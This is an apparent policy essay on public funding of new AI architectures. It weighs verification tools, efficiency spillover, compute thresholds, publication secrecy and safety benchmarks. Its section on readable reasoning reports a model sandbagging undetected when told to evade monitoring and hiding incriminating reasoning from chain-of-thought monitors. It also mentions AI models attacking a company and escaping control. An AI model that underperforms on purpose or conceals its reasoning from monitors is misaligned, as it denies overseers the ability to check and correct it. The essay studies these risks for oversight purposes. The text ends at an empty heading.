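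ARIA then dropped its planned second call for projects on physical systems such as energy grids, though it let existing projects finish. Most of its applied work is now on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

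One reason for the change is that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis she updated in May 2026. The programme therefore puts more weight on making society resilient to AI and less on changing how companies deploy it. ARIA hasn't given up on guarantees, but it has moved away from the goal that would have done most to replace unguarded systems with guarded ones.

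Cybersecurity gives the programme a fairly strong answer to critics. A firewall with a sound proof blocks any attack the proof covers, whether a person or an AI launches it. In a project run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, formally verified components withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a helicopter. Such proofs took a lot of expert work, but AI might greatly reduce it.

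The tools could also speed up frontier AI, and Dalrymple has been open about this. He told ARIA that the agency would release its toolkit as open source so that frontier companies could use it "to advance formal reasoning capabilities". He called this a "win-win", since models better at proof would make the tools more useful. He also pointed out that a proof checker gives training feedback that is hard for a model to cheat, because the model must be right in every case, not just the tested ones.

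This reply accepts that spillover will happen and argues that this kind is good. That might be true if the gain were mostly in careful proof, but a model that learns to write long, correct proofs may also get better at planning and programming. Dalrymple could add that such abilities are coming anyway, which was his reason for cancelling the £18 million strand. But the more the toolkit helps frontier companies, the harder it is to claim that they would have made the same progress without it.

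### Replacing a risky system or strengthening it

The same kind of verifier can reduce people's reliance on a risky AI system or make that system more powerful. Two hypothetical cases show the difference.

In the first example, a grid operator is about to let a general-purpose AI agent balance electricity supply and demand. Its engineers instead write a mathematical model of the grid and specify limits for voltage and frequency. They train a small neural network to control the grid and produce a proof that it will stay within those limits. A verifier checks the proof before the controller goes into service. A monitor then compares the real grid with the model, and if the two stop matching, a simple backup controller takes over.

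The operator no longer needs the general-purpose agent. The new controller has learned only to run a grid, so it can't write malware or plan a fraud, and a frontier developer would find little in it to copy. It is a substitute in the sense of differential technology development, because it gives the operator a similar benefit with less risk. Frontier AI may still have helped find the proof, but it has no access to the grid's controls.

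In the second case, a software company already uses a frontier agent to write security patches. The company uses a proof checker and accepts only patches with a proof that they meet the specification. *AI Safety* (2026) gives a similar example, in which Scientist AI instead forecasts the consequences of an agent's patch before anyone deploys it.

Suppose the agent writes a correct patch, with a valid proof, in 30% of its attempts. If it makes ten independent attempts and the checker picks out any that work, the company gets a correct patch about 97% of the time. (The chance that all ten fail is 0.7 to the tenth power, or just under 3%.) The company now has a much more capable system, even though the agent's neural network hasn't changed.

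A checker may make a company's AI agent safer if the company would have used the agent just as much without it. But greater reliability encourages greater use. If the checker cut the rate of harmful errors by 90% and the company then gave the agent 20 times as much work, the number of harmful errors would double.

The developer could go further and use the checker's results to train its next model, rewarding it for each patch that passes. That model would write better patches even with the checker switched off, and it could apply those skills to work that has no written specification. There is good reason to expect this to work, because a 2025 paper in *Nature*, listed in the further reading of Ammann's thesis, describes a system that reached Olympiad level in formal mathematics through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success.

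The checker's code could be identical in both cases, but the operator had to give up the general-purpose agent and pay for a controller that could do only one job, while the software company gave up nothing. That makes the company's use of the checker much easier to sell. A government that pays for an open-source verifier and leaves the rest to the market should probably expect more uses like the company's than like the operator's.

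## The case that such funding speeds up dangerous AI

The case for withholding public money from new architectures is strongest if the research succeeds. If a design fails, the government loses its grant, but companies outside the government's control can use a successful design, and they have the most computing power to use it with. Critics see several ways this could bring dangerous AI sooner or make it harder to supervise. Some require a breakthrough, while others require only one useful component.

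### Replacing the transformer or improving it

A new design could overtake the transformer. SPRIND hopes for this when it asks its teams for tenfold improvements, but a frontier developer could switch to the winning design and train it on far more chips than those teams can afford. The developer would gain capability at once, and would then have to check which of its safety methods still worked, because some depend on how transformers process text. Any single grant will probably not produce such a design, because none has displaced the transformer since 2017.

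A grant can also speed up frontier AI without producing a rival to the transformer, because a developer may use only one part of a new design. OpenAI appears to have done this with GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI used "recurrent depth" in a portion of the model. An ordinary transformer passes each token through its layers once. A transformer with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, passes it through the same block of layers several times, so the model does more processing without getting bigger. According to Kahn, studies have found that looped transformers can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

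The first report of the technique came from an anonymous source. Hashim (2026) notes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny it. The case suggests that a frontier company will change part of its architecture to save computation, though whether public money helped to develop such techniques is a separate question.

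### What happens to the savings

A company that can train the same model for a tenth of the cost could simply spend less. It could also keep its budget and train a much better model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects of cheaper training, which they adapted from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys higher performance. They write the relationship as

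p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on training, f_h converts it into computation at current chip prices, and f_a converts the computation into performance. A new architecture improves f_a, the algorithmic efficiency, even if chips get no cheaper.

Suppose a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks, takes 5,000 units of computation to train with today's methods. A frontier developer can use 1,000 units, a mid-sized company 100 and a university group one.

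| Gain in algorithmic efficiency | Units needed for the ability | Who can train a model with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | Nobody |
| Tenfold | 500 | The frontier developer |
| Hundredfold | 50 | The developer and the company |
| Ten-thousandfold | 0.5 | All three |

The frontier developer gets the capability first. By the time the company can copy it, the developer can train models with 20 times the effective compute that the capability requires, and may have found a more dangerous one. Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will usually appear first at the largest spenders and then spread. Both steps can be quick. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, partly because chips had improved.

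Society can prepare during the period between the first and second gains in the table. The frontier developer has found the ability, but weaker actors don't have it yet, and the developer can use its better models to build defences, for instance by repairing software flaws before attackers find them. If each tenfold gain took two years, this period would also last two years. A published breakthrough that delivered the second gain all at once would remove this time to prepare.

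More time for defence helps only where defence is feasible. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not make it easy to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. The access effect could therefore be dangerous in biology even if the leading developers stayed well ahead and behaved responsibly.

This model is conceptual and doesn't estimate the speed of either effect. It also starts from two assumptions that its creators later relax, which strengthens the case against open funding. The first is that spending stays constant, but the leading companies have raised theirs much faster than others. The second is that everyone shares in each improvement, but by 2023 frontier developers had already become reluctant to publish their methods, which slows the spread of new capabilities to weaker actors. A publicly funded lab that releases its code gives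 those actors what the companies keep secret.

### More competitors and weaker rules

New laboratories could add to the competitive pressure on existing ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that actors racing to build artificial general intelligence accept some loss of safety for a competitive advantage. They write mainly about states, but companies can face the same temptation. A company that delays a product by six months for extra tests may lose customers to a rival that skips them.

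Germany's aim of building at least three frontier companies in Europe could also make voluntary restraint harder. If five companies agree to delay a risky technique, and each has an independent 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all five do so is 59%. Adding three companies lowers it to 43%. Real companies watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but one defection can still give the rest a reason to follow.

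This is a weaker argument than the one about efficiency. The leading companies already compete intensely, and a small newcomer might not change their plans. It might even be more careful than they are. The argument is stronger if a new architecture makes the newcomer a serious competitor, which is also the only case in which the German programme would have met its goal.

More efficient designs can weaken rules based on training compute. Suppose a law requires safety tests for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a level that GPT-4 was the first to pass. If a new design reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation, a developer can train a GPT-4-level model with 10²⁴ operations and avoid the tests. The regulator can lower the limit tenfold, but the law will then also cover weaker models that use older designs.

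Such rules would remain useful for a while, because the largest developers would probably put their savings into bigger training runs and stay above the limit. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect oversight of large spenders to address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Second-rank developers would be the first to fall below the limit, and their models might by then have abilities that had worried regulators a few years earlier.

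### Losing readable reasoning

A new architecture could also make AI more dangerous without speeding it up. Today's reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering hard problems. Developers can have another program read these steps and flag harmful plans. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that chains of thought were one of the few ways to piece together what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

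The transformer's structure helps make this possible. While the model is producing a token, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. It can return to the bottom only through the text the model has written. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) concludes that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory for any sufficiently long series of dependent steps. The paper calls the resulting opportunity for oversight fragile. A model could write harmless-looking text while doing the incriminating part of its reasoning internally, and some dangerous actions may not require much reasoning.

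They also warn that new architectures could remove the need for models to write down their reasoning. If a model can feed its internal state back into itself, it can reason for longer in lists of numbers that people can't yet read reliably. Some researchers call this "neuralese".

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, give a way to measure the risk. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of calculations that a system can do between one readable step and the next. The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, calculated upper limits for the company's Gemma 3 models. For the largest, which has 27 billion parameters, the limit is

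11,322 + 20 × log₂T

where T is the length of the text in tokens. Doubling the text therefore adds only 20 steps to more than 11,000. In a recurrent network, each token's state depends on the state before it, so hidden reasoning can also run along the text. The limit then grows roughly in proportion to L + T, where L is the number of layers. For a long text, doubling the length nearly doubles the limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that "we may want to avoid recurrent architectures" for this reason.

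This counts against some alternatives to the transformer more than others. State-space models are recurrent, but their linear updates let a computer combine the steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Counted the same way, their opaque depth should grow only with the logarithm of the text's length. A funder who wanted to protect readable reasoning would therefore have less reason to avoid these models than designs that loop freely over their own internal states.

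Pachocki defended Astra by saying that its computation is at most about twice as deep as GPT-4's. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* shows why this could be reassuring. If a model with four layers runs its two middle layers three times, each token passes through eight layers, as in an ordinary eight-layer transformer. Developers have been adding layers for years, so a modest loop doesn't raise a new safety problem. Unlimited looping would be different, but developers can't yet train models to do it well, partly because the models learn to reason from human writing.

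Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without getting caught. OpenAI did not attribute this to the architecture, and it found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

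Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, gave small open models a hint, told them to hide it, and checked whether their written reasoning showed that they had used it. When the models looped more often, their written reasoning revealed less on some kinds of problem but not on others. Looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

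OpenAI's researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as companies scale them up, with or without a new architecture. Their paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, found that models reason better without written steps when they are better at predicting text in general, and also after some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning can also increase models' control over what they write. Their forecast weakens the claim that architecture research is mainly to blame, but it also gives governments a reason not to fund another source of the problem.

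Many of the experts who criticised Astra were more concerned about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might. Two commenters on *13 arguments about a transition to neuralese AIs* agreed that every AI company would adopt hidden reasoning if it gave meaningfully better capabilities. If they are right, a laboratory that publishes an efficient method for hidden reasoning can't assume that frontier developers won't use it.

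### Why earlier arrival could matter

If dangerous AI is coming anyway, delaying it helps only if people can use the extra time. Some safety work is hard to speed up. Even if a government doubles a research budget in a year, it can't double the number of experienced researchers that quickly. Passing a law or negotiating a treaty may take years however many people work on it.

Suppose that dangerous systems are eight years away and reliable ways to control them are ten years away, leaving a two-year gap in which the systems exist without reliable controls. If a funded breakthrough brings the systems one year closer and does nothing for safety research, the gap grows to three years. If it also brings the control methods forward by six months, the gap grows to two and a half years. The harm is therefore the difference between the two accelerations, which can be much smaller than the acceleration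 of the dangerous systems alone.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe an argument that safety research advances mostly because frontier AI does. Better models give researchers more realistic systems to study, and may eventually do some of the research themselves. On this view, delaying frontier AI would delay safety research by about as much, so it would gain little and perhaps nothing.

Some safety work needs a powerful model, such as testing whether a particular model deceives its users, but training inspectors and agreeing on rules depend on one much less. Even research that needs a powerful model takes time once the model exists. A team that gets a new model every six months may still be studying the last one when the next arrives. The need for powerful models therefore probably reduces the benefit of delay without removing it.

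The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, thinks the world may need far more time than any grant decision could provide. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the MIRI governance team's May 2025 agenda, Barnett and Scher (2025) favour an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI until the field could justify confidence that progress was safe, "potentially requiring decades of dedicated research". Countries would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work when they chose to.

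The agenda concentrates on computing power. It covers how governments could use controls on specialised chips to enforce a long moratorium, and how much computing they would have to monitor. It also covers how developers could keep algorithmic secrets secure and how governments could encourage this. It leaves open what means of control exist besides compute and security.

More efficient architectures would make a halt of this kind harder to enforce. Barnett and Scher observe that frontier training is now fairly easy to detect because it takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. If inspectors can find any cluster of 10,000 chips but usually miss clusters of 1,000, a tenfold gain in efficiency would let a violator use a hidden 1,000-chip cluster for training that once required 10,000 chips. A government that supported the halt would therefore have reason to restrict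 efficiency research as well as large training runs.

Withholding grants is a far smaller step, because companies could still do the same research with their own money and other governments could still fund it. A person who accepts MIRI's view of the danger could support it as a modest delay, but the delay would be far shorter than the decades envisaged in the agenda.

### Other dangers and stored compute

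In 2002, Bostrom made an opposing case for getting superintelligence early, arguing that delay would leave people exposed for longer to the other threats that superintelligence might prevent.

Whether delay lowers the overall risk depends on how likely other catastrophes are each year and how much a year of preparation reduces the risk from AI. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent other catastrophes that have a 0.1% chance of happening each year. If another year of preparation lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9.5%, the delay would remove five times as much risk as it added. If preparation lowered it only to 9.95%, the delay would add more risk than it removed. Nobody can measure these rates well, but people who think that advanced AI is the greater danger, and that preparation works, can consistently reply to Bostrom that delay is worthwhile. Barnett and Scher go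 further and expect the first superintelligent systems to escape human control by default, in which case hurrying to build them would not bring protection from other catastrophes.

A second objection is that available computing power would keep growing during a delay, because chips keep improving and companies keep building data centres. If researchers discover an efficient design later, they will have far more computing power to run it on, and AI could improve suddenly instead of gradually. Society would then have less time to notice a problem and respond.

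This objection applies more directly to a halt on training than to a refusal to fund architecture research. Under a halt, powerful chips could sit unused until the agreement ended or somebody broke it. If governments merely withhold grants, companies keep using their chips to train transformers. But a late breakthrough would still cause a jump in capabilities, and the effect of the delay depends on how capable AI has to be before it becomes dangerous.

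Suppose the computation used in the largest training runs doubles every six months, roughly the trend since 2010 that Pilz and colleagues cite, and set today's level at 1. A breakthrough today that multiplies effective compute by ten raises it to 10 at once, and the continued growth in computation brings it to 160 after two years. If the same breakthrough comes two years later, effective compute rises gradually to 16 and then jumps to 160.

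If AI becomes dangerous at a level of 12, the delay postpones the danger by about 20 months, and AI approaches that level gradually. If it becomes dangerous at 100, the delay postpones the danger by only about four months, and AI passes that level in a single jump. The objection is therefore serious when dangerous AI is just beyond what the existing architecture can reach. It is even stronger if the new design's advantage grows with scale, because the later jump would then be more than tenfold.

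Critics of funding can answer that an early breakthrough may also increase the supply of chips. More efficient AI is more useful per dollar, so companies might earn more from it and build larger data centres. In that case, effective compute after two years would be higher than 160, and the gradual path would reach the dangerous level sooner than in the example.

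## The case for funding with conditions

A government that pays for research can choose the projects, see the results before the public does and influence when they come out. It has far less control over research that companies fund themselves. Supporters of conditional funding want governments to use their control over publicly funded work to keep most of the safety benefit of new architectures while giving frontier developers less to adopt.

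### Four conditions and whom they bind

Choosing projects by their expected safety gain restricts only the funder. In *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025), the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, urged the US government to develop safety and security technologies before potentially destabilizing ones. For research into how AI models reach their outputs, it recommended prizes and advance promises to buy any solution that meets set criteria, so the government would pay only if somebody succeeded. A funder could offer a similar prize for an architecture whose reasoning people can read. But competitors could publish or sell what they learn unless the rules forbid it.

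A capability review before the grant requires applicants to explain what a frontier developer could do with their results if the project worked. Independent reviewers then estimate how much the results would speed up frontier AI. They can recommend refusing the grant or changing the design, which is much easier before anyone has built it.

If funders require safety results at each stage, teams that want the next payment have to produce them. Germany and Britain already pay in stages, so they would only need to add the tests. The tests have to fit the timetable, though. EPSRC planned for its winning lab to apply for the main grant about six months after starting work. A team could test a small model in that time, but could hardly learn how a large one fails.

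The funder has to put limits on publication in the original contract, because it has much less leverage once the results exist. These limits bind only the researchers and their universities, so a company that discovers the same method a month later can use it at once and can also publish it.

### Who gains from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain when publishing AI research helps people who want to misuse it more than people who defend against misuse. Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have found the knowledge anyway or can't apply it. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to use the result but not to discover it themselves. Defenders gain if the paper alerts them to a danger or helps them find a remedy, as long as the remedy works and is easy to spread.

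Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders, because a company can write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often more like the lock case. When criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, they exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which nobody can patch. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research is bad for security in a significant fraction of cases. Their analysis leaves out other benefits of publication, such as economic growth, so it doesn't settle whether to publish.

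Their main analysis covers deliberate misuse, but in an appendix they suggest extending it to people who use a technology carelessly, such as a frontier developer that builds a dangerous system by accident. The appendices also distinguish the parts of a publication by whom each part helps. Trained weights help people who can't afford the training, and code helps the less skilled. A strong scientific idea helps the most capable groups, which can write their own code. A funder that publishes the paper but withholds the code would therefore slow down weak actors and hardly affect frontier developers.

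Shevlane and Dafoe recommend that researchers deciding whether to publish ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. They reject the common justification that somebody else will publish the same thing soon. This standard is demanding for a science ministry with a small share of the world's research money, because its restraint achieves little if researchers with other funding publish. Funders therefore have a good reason to agree on common conditions.

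### The precedent in biology

The United States already attaches conditions of this kind to biological research. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes a July 2026 policy that bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and adds review and reporting requirements for the life sciences generally. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that the banned work makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways, for example by making it spread more easily or resist treatment. According to the law firm Butler Snow's *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research*, earlier rules relied mainly on lists, and the new ones use a broader assessment of risk.

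The penalties extend beyond a single project. PolicyRisk, summarising the 2025 executive order behind the policy, writes that violators may lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years. A university with hundreds of such grants has a strong reason to comply. The order also called for a separate strategy on research without federal money, because funding conditions don't apply to it. This gap matters more in AI, where the leading developers pay for their own research.

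A required review can also stop very little in practice. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports that the federal panel set up to vet such experiments after 2017 reviewed only a handful and allowed almost all of them. Scientists may have stopped proposing the riskiest work, but a panel can't stop projects that aren't sent to it. The rules have also been unstable. The government introduced a new policy in 2024 and quickly rescinded it (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025).

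Most biologists can do useful work without making a virus more transmissible, so a rule can forbid that outcome. The comparable outcome in AI would be better performance for the same computation, which many architecture grants are meant to achieve. A funder that copied the American rule would ban much of its own programme, so it would have to weigh each project's benefits against its risks instead.

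### MIRI's years of secrecy

In November 2018, MIRI adopted a stricter publication rule than most funders would consider. Under the policy in its *2018 Update* (2018), most results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Axios called this the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about openness.

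Some of the secret work was much like architecture research. MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small corrections. It wanted the alternative to be transparent from the start and easier to align with the goals its makers intended.

MIRI couldn't tell whether success would also speed up AI in general. The work might resemble interval arithmetic, which gives upper and lower bounds for every result and so makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. Publishing something like that would be safe. But it might instead resemble probability theory, which can't classify a picture by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI thought it could take years to find out which it was, and concluded that it should be slow to release anything.

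MIRI also expected secrecy to help its research. Its staff had been avoiding ideas that might have dangerous uses, and they reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. MIRI expected substantial drawbacks too, including harder recruitment and fundraising and less feedback from outsiders.

Two years later, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* that the project had "largely failed". He was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. A MIRI employee, answering questions about *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, said that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had also resulted in essentially nothing, though he still considered it the right bet. In the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, the organisation said it expected to put policy and communications ahead of research.

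None of this proves that secrecy caused the failure, since ambitious projects often fail without secrecy too. Nor does it show that secrecy can contain a breakthrough, because MIRI had none to contain. There is better evidence on how secrecy affects daily work. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) describes a later MIRI team, which Kwa joined in 2022. Soares withheld most of his detailed ideas from the team because they were close to capability insights, and the team needed his approval to pass on the ones he did share. Members often couldn't tell which of the team's own ideas were derived from his, so they had a strong incentive to share nothing.

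### A hypothetical grant for a memory module

Suppose a university group asks a government for €3 million to build a memory module that lets a model process long inputs with a tenth of the computing resources. The module would compress the keys and values of older text into far fewer entries and look up only the ones it needed. The group's safety case is that the module would also keep a readable log of these lookups, so an inspector could see which passages led to an answer.

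Before the grant, a reviewer can see two problems from the design alone. The module fits into an existing transformer, and it would work just as well without the log, which is the safety feature. A frontier developer could therefore adopt the module for the saving and leave out the log.

The reviewer can also put rough limits on how much computation a developer would save. If long inputs account for a share s of the developer's computation, the module would save 0.9s of the total, which is 18% if s is 20% and 72% if s is 80%. Companies rarely publish this share, and nobody knows yet whether the module works, so the reviewer can't narrow the range much.

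The reviewer therefore asks for a different design, in which the model can find old passages only through short written labels. A developer who removed the labels should then lose the saving too. The funder approves €300,000 for eight months and reserves the right in the contract to delay publication.

After eight months, the group has trained some small models and run three tests. It puts a safety instruction on the first page of a 300-page document and checks whether the model still follows it at the end. It hides facts in the text and checks whether the labels lead to the right passages. It also replaces the labels with unreadable lists of numbers to see how much of the saving remains. Suppose the model follows the instruction as reliably as an ordinary transformer and the labels are right 90% of the time, but the saving is still eightfold without readable labels.

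The reviewer now knows that the new design hasn't solved the problem, because a developer could drop the labels and keep most of the saving. The funder could stop here, having spent a tenth of the money. It could also continue because readable labels may help cautious users, but it would then have good reason to restrict publication.

In the next stage the group trains larger models, and an independent team repeats the tests confidentially. If the saving holds steady as the models grow, the reviewer can predict with some confidence that it would help a frontier developer. By then, though, a dozen people know how to build the module.

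The funder then has to decide what to publish. It can release the three tests at once, because they help any developer check a long-input system and reveal little about how to build one. It holds back the module for a year, while sharing it with a government testing institute and a few outside laboratories. Withholding only the code would achieve little, because frontier developers would learn where to look even from an announcement that the method works. If one of them would have found the method within four months anyway, the year of secrecy delays that developer by at most four months.

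### Checking, foresight and departures

Secrecy makes research harder to check. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that in some areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried, or what failed. Kwa says that when an outside researcher reviewed his team's work, he pointed out problems that would have made Kwa leave earlier if he had known about them. Secrecy is a serious drawback for an architecture meant as a backup. If few outsiders have tested it, nobody can be sure that it fails differently from a transformer, and companies can't switch to a design they have never seen.

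Supporters of conditions would delay publication temporarily and let selected outsiders test the design in the meantime. Conjecture, an AI safety company that made non-disclosure its default, argued that this default lets it decide in advance what to publish instead of trying to limit the damage afterwards. A funder can always release a paper later but can't take one back. This arrangement works well enough for a one-year delay but badly for an indefinite one, because a few chosen laboratories will miss flaws that thousands of users would find. Kwa suggests instead keeping research public until it produces impressive results, then making it private. That allows early criticism but lets competitors see which direction looks promising.

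Reviewers will also fail to foresee some effects. When OpenAI held back its largest GPT-2 models in 2019, one objection was that the models' output was too hard to steer to be useful for disinformation, but research soon began to make it easier to steer. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend judging the whole family of methods that a paper might lead to.

Supporters of conditions reply that the most important effect is often easy to foresee. The application promises a tenfold saving, which frontier developers would obviously want. Staged funding can reveal some of the less obvious effects before the government has spent most of the money. But if reviewers judge whole families of methods, almost any efficient architecture will look risky. They could then reject nearly everything or, like the biology panel, approve nearly everything.

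Stopping people from leaving is harder. A contract can forbid researchers to take unpublished code to a new employer, but they will still remember which approaches failed. Limits on publication may encourage them to leave, since academic careers depend on papers. Their knowledge would then help one company and hardly anyone else. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article on the news site Transformer, reports that companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI have restricted what their staff can publish since about 2022.

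A funder can offer longer contracts and more computing time, and let students publish the safety tests while the module stays private. Supporters can also point out that many of these researchers would have joined a company sooner without the grant. This is a fair reply for researchers who already had company offers, but a weaker one for the doctoral students the grant trained, because some of them might never have worked on architectures otherwise.

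## Which alternative research areas reduce risk on balance

A funder that attaches safety conditions to its grants still has to choose what to fund before anyone has results. If some research areas reliably did more for safety than for capability, it could fund those and leave the rest to companies. Attempts to measure the difference suggest that a funder can tell fairly well which methods favor safety once somebody has tested them, but that the research area alone is a poor guide.

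### Comparing safety gains with capability gains

The usual starting point is *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022). It proposes that anyone who develops a safety method should measure how much it improves both a safety goal and general capabilities, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks.

The main example is anomaly detection, or noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. A more accurate image classifier is usually better at this too, so a researcher can raise the detection score just by improving accuracy. Other methods raise the score while leaving accuracy about the same, and only these make the classifier safer than the existing trend toward better classifiers would have made it anyway.

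Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that researchers try to improve a "safety-capabilities ratio", and that the more cautious ones try to leave general capabilities unchanged. However, the method with the better ratio does not always have the larger net benefit. Suppose method X adds 10 points to a safety score and 2 to a capability score, while method Y adds 30 and 15. X has the better ratio, 5 against 2. But if a point of capability does as much harm as a point of safety does good, Y has a net gain of 15 and X only 8. If it does twice as much harm, Y's net gain is zero and X's is 6. Nobody knows which weighting is right, and Hendrycks and Mazeika think that greater capability can either help or harm safety.

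One proposal is to measure capability by such things as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of images, or reward in Atari games, but these measures can miss efficiency gains from new architectures. A state-space model that matched a transformer's accuracy with a tenth of the computation would show no gain on an accuracy test, although a frontier developer would want that saving. A funder should therefore compare the new design with a transformer given the same amount of computation, on both long and short inputs.

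Some researchers say they have to advance capabilities to study the safety problems of future systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that other people will advance capabilities anyway, and that plenty of neglected safety problems can be studied without doing so. This reply is only partly convincing for new architectures. Capability research in general isn't neglected, but governments fund new architectures because they think companies neglect them, so the progress might not happen without the grant.

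### The Safetywashing study

Hendrycks and Mazeika later joined a larger team that tested whether popular safety benchmarks (standard tests that give each model a score) measure anything separate from general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the team's term for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each test so that all had the same average and spread. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then gave them the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differed most:

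c = B·w

Here B is the table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test, w is the list of weights, and c gives each model's capability score. This single score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. In a separate analysis of 27 base models, which have had no training as assistants, it accounted for about 78%.

The team then ranked the chat models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. This correlation is 1 if the two rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

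| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Coping with deliberately difficult text | ANLI | 0.82 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
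| Avoiding stereotypes in ambiguous questions | BBQ Ambiguous | −0.37 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks the team examined had high correlations. The team called anything below 0.4 low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82.

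Their most useful finding for a funder is that they could not easily predict whether a benchmark would correlate with capability. ANLI and the jailbreak tests both measure "adversarial robustness", or resistance to inputs designed to cause mistakes. People give similar reasons for treating both as separate from capability, yet ANLI scores have a strong positive correlation with it and jailbreak scores a negative one. Even two measures of the same property can disagree. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, correlated with accuracy at 0.96 across chat models, because its formula also rewards being right. A measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20.

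A high correlation between a safety property and capabilities suggests that more capable models will probably acquire the property anyway, so a grant to improve it adds less safety. It doesn't show that research on the property will speed up capabilities. Richer countries have cleaner water, but a grant for water filters may do little to make a country rich. To measure spillover, researchers have to apply the new method to a model and see what else improves, as Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed.

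A high correlation between a safety benchmark and capability can mean either that the problem was never separate from capability or that researchers have solved it. Ren and colleagues hope that researchers will find training techniques that make safety improve along with capability, so that later models become safer automatically. If such a technique became standard, the benchmark for the safety property it improves would then correlate highly with capability.

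The correlations can also change as models improve. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the study, notes that TruthfulQA scores had been less closely related to scale among weaker models, and suggests that sycophancy might change in the same way. The eight chat models whose capability scores are listed are all transformers, so the results provide little evidence about whether a different architecture would have the same pattern.

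### Later tests of the idea

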